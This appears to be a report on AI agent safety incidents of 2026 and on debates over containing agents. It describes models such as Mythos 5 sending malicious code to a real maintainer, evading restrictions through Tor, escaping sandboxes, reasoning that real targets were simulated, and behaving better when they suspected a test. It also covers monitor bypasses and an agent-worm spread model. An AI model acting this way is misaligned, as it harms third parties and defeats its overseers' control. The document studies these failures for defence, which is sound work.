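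UK AISI found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute's security staff first noticed the problem on 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Mythos 5 was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute concedes that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

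A badly configured prompt led some of the agents to believe that their task had no solution within the rules. Agents in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also had reason to think their task was impossible. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents in some other runs overstepped even with the instructions they needed.

### Replaying the attack with better information

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, learning that they were real should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at the institute by replaying the attack.

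A model can process only so much text at once, so during long tasks the software around an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. The model resumed its task for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated the responses to its actions. The researchers ran 25 replays per model at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer.

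The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but didn't stop it from continuing. With about four of them, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) They then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still continued in 3 of 25 replays, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

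These results look worse than Anthropic's reruns of a different attack, in which telling Mythos 5 plainly that the internet was real stopped it from publishing its package by the original route. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference. The institute put its clarifications in a long summary of work already aimed at the maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that operators would often put such instructions in the prompt instead. But an agent on a long job often learns important facts partway through and needs to act on those too.

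Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Models that stopped usually did not undo their earlier actions against the maintainer.

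### Why correct answers didn't stop the attack

This gap may have causes other than hypocrisy. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems appeared in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model. A direct question may have raised an issue that was absent from the model's reasoning during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of Anthropic's training to check.

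Mythos 5 also reasoned badly when it considered the issue. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. As in Anthropic's test, it sometimes took the date, 2026, as a sign that everything was staged. It also argued circularly that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because responsible designers would never make an exercise depend on attacking one.

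The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they compared. All the invalid arguments favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, which the researchers see as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the maintainer was real, so a model arguing that he or she was simulated had few good arguments available, whatever its motives. More persuasively, when the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although nothing it had seen supported the change.

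Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way for developers to find out how it will behave. Mythos 5 could correctly answer that it should not attack this maintainer and then attack anyway.

### Lower rates in newer models

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each specified a permitted target and began by giving the model a summary of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined its reasoning when it didn't try.

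| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
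| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate can reflect practical limits as well as a model's dispositions. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, mostly because of obstacles such as the difficulty of opening an account. A more capable model with the same dispositions might get past them. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its rate might have been higher if it could have continued.

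Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 improved strikingly, and their stated reasons are the right ones, but they did worse in other tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 rarely started an attack in these challenges, but both often continued the attack in the replays. Mythos 5.1 also did severe harm in a third of Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag runs. That test covered more kinds of harm and gave the model no legitimate way to succeed, so the figures don't necessarily conflict, but they show that how often a model behaves badly depends heavily on the situation.

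### Models that suspect a test

The newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the challenge was really a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time, and the newer models did this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models that suspected such a test generally didn't attack. They think this may partly explain Opus 5.5's good record, but they can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment.

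If all 300 of Opus 5.5's runs are good evidence, seeing no attacks suggests a true attack rate below about 1%. But if the model suspected a test in 270 of them and always behaves well when it does, only the other 30 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Its true attack rate when it doesn't suspect a test could then be as high as about 10%.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of tests explains the lower rates. An experiment that changes only whether the model believes it is being tested would help to settle this. The blogger peralice ran a small one in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), using a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark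 measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

These results are tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and cheating on a task is much less serious than attacking a stranger. Still, the results differ between models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model, so the extra line's lack of effect on Fable 5.1 is some evidence that Mythos 5.1's low attack rate wasn't just a response to being tested. A clean test record for Fable 5.2 deserves much less trust. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the restricted form of that model, measures awareness of tests but gives almost no estimate of how that awareness changes the model's behaviour.

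### Safer tests and weaker evidence

After the incident, the institute began building finer network controls and live monitoring for its cyber ranges, and it now requires testers to justify any internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is right, because the maintainer had never agreed to take part in an experiment, and a less careful one might have accepted the code.

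But tight limits make a test less like real use, where an agent deals with actual colleagues, customers and websites. Simulating these people and sites protects strangers, but the model may detect the simulation. In 89% of the simulated challenges, output from GPT-6 Astra, the most capable OpenAI model in the study, stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason.

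Better disguise may not be enough. In April, UK AISI reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running in one of its sandboxes, had worked out the institute's name and inferred a staff member's identity, despite initial attempts to prevent this.

Giving a model internet access doesn't guarantee clear evidence either. Mythos 5 was attacking a real person on the real internet and still said that its target was simulated. Models sometimes make this claim even in ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% of its internal traffic. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model correctly says that nothing is real, because it might say the same when it is wrong.

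With that rule, testers know how to treat bad conduct in a simulation, but good conduct from a model that suspects it is being tested remains hard to interpret. Similarly, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September to state that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Testers can reduce the conflict, though not remove it, by testing what a model can do separately from what it would choose to do. To measure whether a model can hack, they can often supply the tools in advance and cut the internet connection, and it matters less if the model knows it is in a test. To learn what it would choose to do, they need a situation that the model takes to be real, though its actions needn't have real effects. For example, they could let an agent read live websites but hold anything it tries to send until a person has checked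 it. However, the delays might reveal to the model that it is in a test, and even a request to read a page can carry information out.

The institute also lost some of its access because of the incident. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute's pre-release tests. The institute's own results for that model appeared on 23 October, more than seven weeks after Anthropic published its system card.

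## The dispute over whether sandboxes will hold stronger models

Security engineers and alignment researchers drew nearly opposite lessons from the incidents of summer 2026. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) tried to judge between them. The security engineers think the AI companies just need competent infrastructure. They argue that engineers already know how to build sandboxes that work, and that a security team with the power to overrule researchers would have prevented the break-outs. The alignment researchers think no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, and that agents in training will always need some contact with the world outside the sandbox. If so, the only lasting remedy is an agent that doesn't want to do harm.

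### Whether anyone has tried proper containment

Green agrees with the security camp about what has happened so far. At OpenAI, the chief information security officer's team looked after products, but the trouble came from research. No security team there seemed to have clear authority over training runs. Staff rebuilt the package service in July without fixing a known flaw in its operating system. Green concludes that outsiders can't yet tell whether the models or the infrastructure is to blame.

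Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes an open model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right software around it. He thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. InfoQ (2026) reports that some commentators suspected the phrase "rogue AI" was marketing.

The complaint is fair, but the failure of a bad sandbox is weak evidence about whether a good one will hold. OpenAI's later tests, in which its models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, are somewhat better evidence for the alignment camp, though the security camp also recommends finding such holes before an agent in training does.

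### A guard at the gate

Green leans towards the alignment camp on the next argument, which is that an agent needs information to do useful work, and most information comes through a connection that also carries data out. Green compares a sandbox with such a connection to a prison with impregnable walls and a front gate open all day for visitors and packages. The walls are still useful because they force all the traffic through one gate, but safety depends on inspecting that traffic.

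The sandbox also keeps changing. Green quotes an anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team who describes thousands of researchers constantly adding tools and software to the environments where models train. Any of these changes can break an assumption that the security relied on.

No human could read everything that agents send and receive, or reliably recognise disguised stolen data. So Green expects the inspector to be another model, probably a cheaper and less capable one, and calls it a warden. But developers who can't build a model they trust can't build a trustworthy warden either.

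There is some evidence that AI wardens are fallible. When METR and Redwood's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Johann Rehberger, whose work Willison describes, found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that by his count works 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode's classifier let the harmful program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to shut it down. Christodorescu and colleagues say nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule.

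Green's conclusion still seems slightly too strong. A warden has a narrower job than the agent it watches, so developers don't have to trust it with as much. It can also work alongside fixed rules. In Muse, Meta's personal agent, classifiers outside the sandbox assess each action, but an ordinary deterministic program makes the decision. However, fixed rules can't judge whether an innocent-looking email contains a secret, so Green is right about that part of the job.

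### Isolated agents that read the same things

Green's main worry, which belongs to neither camp, is that today's agents are mostly willing to help but are bad at telling who is entitled to give them orders. OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes, yet they took instructions from one another through the shared package service. A sandbox keeps one agent out of another's files and memory, but it doesn't stop them from communicating through a third place where one can write and the other can read, such as an inbox, a shared document, a chat channel or a public website.

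Personal agents have many such places in common, so Green expects a worm, a message that takes over an agent and makes it send the message on to other agents. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, although Green knew of no case outside a laboratory. Lemmer-Webber had made a similar prediction in March in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (2026), after someone compromised a software package and used it to install an agent on about 4,000 users' machines.

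Whether a worm spreads among AI agents depends on how many others each hijacked agent writes to (k) and what fraction of those obey and pass the message on (q). Each hijacked agent produces k × q new cases on average. With k = 50 and q = 1%, that is 0.5, and an outbreak that starts with one agent dies out after reaching about two in total. With q = 4%, it is 2, so new cases double each round and the tenth round adds about 1,000. Limiting each agent to ten recipients would reduce the figure from 2 to 0.4, and the worm would die out.

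Alignment lowers q, the share of assistants a message fools, and access limits lower k, the number of others each assistant can write to, so either could stop the worm. But q probably varies between messages. Copies of one model tend to respond alike, so most messages might fool almost none of them and a few might fool nearly all. Limiting k would then be the safer defence, though few people want an assistant that can write to only ten others.

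Green ends without taking a side. He most fears "a swarm of perfectly amenable agents that never leave their sandboxes", each obeying a person who had no right to instruct it. Willison quoted the passage about worms the next day.

### The case that stronger models will get out

Models are quickly getting better at finding software flaws, and they can combine several small ones to escape a sandbox. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* says "Containers don't contain", because containers, a common form of isolation, share the host's operating-system kernel. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, reports a security test whose conclusion was that an off-the-shelf virtual machine also exposes too much software to hold a modern agent skilled at hacking.

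Connections make this worse because each one adds software that can fail. If every service an agent can reach has a 2% chance of containing a flaw the agent could exploit, the chance that at least one service has such a flaw is about 10% with five services and 64% with 50. Pirch and colleagues count over 100 vulnerabilities published in roughly the first six months of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that connects to its user's files, accounts and messages. Of these, 46 were critical or high-severity. They think well-known techniques from operating systems could fix many weaknesses in such agents, but that some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design.

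Companies will also find it harder to keep agents' access narrow. Anthropic's engineers observe that as agents become able to do the work of a whole team, companies give up more by not deploying them. Companies will therefore face the most pressure to widen access for the models that are best at exploiting it.

### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them. In August, a month before the essay on sandboxes, Green predicted that major software would probably run out of remotely exploitable flaws within two years, because its makers are starting to scan new code with AI before a person touches it. Green doubts that they will find every flaw but expects them to find most of the ones useful to attackers. The Hugging Face incident also helped defenders a little, because the flaw that OpenAI's agents found in the package service has been reported to the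 service's maker for repair, according to InfoQ.

Green's forecast covers remotely exploitable flaws, which an outsider can use over a network, but not flaws that work only from inside the machine. An agent in a sandbox is already running programs on the machine and can use both kinds, so the forecast is less reassuring about sandboxes than it first appears.

Whether a sandbox will hold a stronger model depends largely on whether its developers first use that model to find and fix flaws. Suppose a sandbox has 20 flaws that would let an agent escape, and the agent has a 10% chance of finding each one. It will find at least one 88% of the time. If the developers first use a similar model to remove 18 of the flaws, the chance falls to 19%. A much stronger model, with a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining two, would escape 75% of the time, unless the developers had used it to find and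 fix more flaws before putting it in the sandbox.

An AI company is well placed to search its sandbox for holes with its newest model, because it has that model before anyone else does. But the sandbox also has to contain that model, which could hide a hole it found if it were misaligned. Repairs also take time, and in Project Glasswing they fell far behind discoveries. Green adds a political risk. Police and intelligence agencies that can no longer break into devices may press companies to build in backdoors, and companies could not patch any that the law required.

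### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Testing cannot show that a sandbox has no flaws, but a mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of flaws in a small enough piece of software. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system core reduced to the few functions that must be trusted. Its developers finished the main proof in 2009, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, and have extended it since.

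The proof shows that the kernel's code matches a precise description of what the kernel should do, for every possible input. A computer program checks each step. Further theorems show that one component can't change another's data (integrity) or read it (confidentiality) without permission.

Confidentiality has a neat definition. Let B be one component, and write s ≈ t when two states of the whole machine look identical to B. Leaving aside any information that the rules allow B to receive, the theorem is roughly

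if s ≈ t, then s′ ≈ t′

where s′ and t′ are the states after the same next step. Suppose two runs of the machine differ only in a password that belongs to B's neighbour. They look the same to B at the start, so they look the same after one step, and then after any number of steps. B never learns anything about the password from what it can see. This holds however clever B is, since intelligence can't find a flaw that isn't there.

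Formal verification is now used in commercial cloud computing. At a 2026 conference, Chong, Dockins and colleagues described Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart on servers with the company's Graviton5 chips. The engine is a small program that sits beneath the ordinary hypervisor and controls which memory each virtual machine can use, so it also protects the virtual machines from the hypervisor, which is harder to verify. Its models and proofs total about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 when Mulligan (2025) announced the engine in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. The proofs cover creating and managing virtual machines and some of the handling of memory faults, but not yet attached devices. Barry (2026) reports that seL4's security proofs now extend to 64-bit Arm processors, including the virtual processors that guest operating systems use.

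*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the idea to the software that turns a model's output into actions. Its proof shows that this software never carries out an action that breaks the rules. The proof assumes the model could return any permitted type of action at any moment, so the result doesn't depend on the model's training, goals or intelligence. For example, if an agent has a "send" action and a rule that mail may go only to approved addresses, the proof would cover every address the model could supply.

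Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal agent framework, so their work is a demonstration rather than a product for offices. Their use of AI agents to write most of the formal material may matter more than the framework, because proofs have been too much work for most software. The original seL4 proof, for example, took about ten person-years for some 9,000 lines of code.

### What the proof leaves out

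Every such proof relies on an incomplete model of the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says its confidentiality proof assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can flow, and says this assumption is known to be false. The proof doesn't cover timing, for example. Two agents on one machine might signal to each other by varying how long operations take, even if neither could read the other's memory. A leak like that would usually be slow, but it could still reveal something as short as a password.

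Somebody also has to set the system up correctly. According to seL4's own account of the proofs, they provide strong security "when used correctly". Integrity, for instance, requires that nobody has given two isolated components write access to each other. The mistake that left Anthropic's evaluations online could have happened even if the software beneath them had been proved correct.

A proof that a sandbox confines an agent also doesn't cover what the agent does through the channels it is allowed to use. If the rules let an agent send messages to a package service, a verified kernel will correctly deliver harmful messages too. Moon and Varshney's guarantee has the same limit, and it holds only if everything the agent does to the outside world passes through the software they verified. It also can't express a rule that an email must be honest. The abstract of a keynote at the seL4 summit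 (2026) states the wider problem: "local correctness does not translate to system reliability." Nor do these proofs cover what people do, such as an administrator approving a request without reading it.

Verified isolation would have changed little in the summer of 2026, because most of the damage came through permitted services and connections that people had left open. Its value should grow as models improve, because more of the remaining danger will come from flaws that only a very capable model could find. It would also make failures easier to trace, since investigators would have good reason to trust the verified core and could concentrate on the settings and services around it.

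### Work with no connection

Some jobs need the internet only at the beginning. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that Homebrew, a popular tool for installing software, is splitting each installation into two stages. It first downloads what it needs, then installs the software offline, using stored files that it can read but not change. An agent could work the same way on a fixed copy of a company's code, on a proof, or on a set of statistics.

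People disagree about how much useful work fits this pattern. In an essay about Apple's assistant Siri, Green compares a disconnected assistant to someone locked in a windowless room with your private files. The files are safe, but the assistant can do little more than summarise messages and draft replies. The comparison is fair for secretarial work, which consists mostly of dealing with other people, but less so for programming or research, where an agent can spend hours on material it received at the start.

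Disconnecting an agent also postpones some of the danger. An agent that writes code offline eventually has to hand it over, and a hidden flaw would take effect when somebody ran the code. Homebrew's developers warn that their sandbox can't make untrusted software safe, because installed applications run with the user's own privileges. Somebody still has to check the agent's work, but they can do it before anyone runs the code and without time pressure.

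### How each tactic fares as models improve

| Tactic | What it mainly depends on | Likely effect of more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a password or connection | Nobody granting the access | Holds, unless the agent can get the access elsewhere |
| Narrow tools | The dangerous function not existing | Mostly holds, but the agent can do more with the remaining functions |
| Permission scoping | People choosing well, and services enforcing the choice | Weakens as jobs become broader |
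| Ordinary sandbox | Software without usable flaws | Weakens, unless defenders find the flaws first |
| Verified sandbox | Accurate hardware models and correct settings | The core holds, and attacks move to whatever surrounds it |
| Egress control | A sound filter, and sound services behind it | Weakens with every service on the list |
| Rate limit | A counter the agent can't alter | The count holds, but each action can do more damage |
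| Segmented deployment | Judgement about whom to trust | Loses value once rivals sell similar models |
| Approval and monitoring | The judgement of a person or another model | Weakens as actions become more numerous and harder to understand |

Limits that rely on judgement are the least likely to hold stronger models. People already approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests, and they will understand less of what a stronger agent proposes. A better monitoring model can make up for some of this, but only if its developers can trust it. Limits that rely on flawless software may or may not hold, depending on whether developers can fix flaws before agents exploit them.

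Withholding access is the most durable limit, because even a smarter agent can't attack a connection that doesn't exist. But the means of access must be missing from everywhere the agent can reach. OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, which they could read because they were already online. Withholding a password is therefore far more reliable when an agent has no connection than when it has a web browser.

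### Whether goal alignment scales any better

The best evidence that it does comes from Siren, a test that Anthropic published in November. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and put something useful, such as a file or a password, just outside. The instructions neither told the models to leave nor gave them permission to. A second, hardened sandbox surrounded the whole test.

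杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that Mythos 5 used what it found outside without reasonable authorisation in 25.8% of cases, and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the figure was between 0.6% and 1.6%. These newer models are at least as capable in most respects, so behaviour and ability can improve together. Alignment also has an advantage over any barrier because it goes wherever the agent goes and applies to gaps that nobody knew about.

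Sceptics can point out that the newer models in the same study still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of cases. Anthropic also isn't sure why their conduct once outside improved so much. Training that rewards respect for boundaries could plausibly explain it, or the models may have noticed that they were being tested. METR (2026) raised this concern months earlier, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and found minor misbehaviour that the alignment tests had missed.

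Moon and Varshney's more basic objection is that training can at best make bad behaviour rare in situations like those the developers anticipated, whereas a proof covers every action the model could choose. They cite experiments in which researchers gave models a hidden bad habit and ordinary safety training failed to remove it. They don't expect models to lose the ability to tell training from real use as they become more capable. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of proofs, since a proof covers only rules that someone has managed to write down, and much of what people want from an agent hasn't been written as rules.

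Siren also found that attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described it, stated its rules and told the model to stop and report any missing permission. Adding auto mode and a tool for reporting weaknesses brought unauthorised use down to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models. If a model ran each of the roughly 1,700 scenarios once, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.2%. Anthropic warns that the results don't measure the risk in real use, and that none of these safeguards replaces fixing the sandbox.
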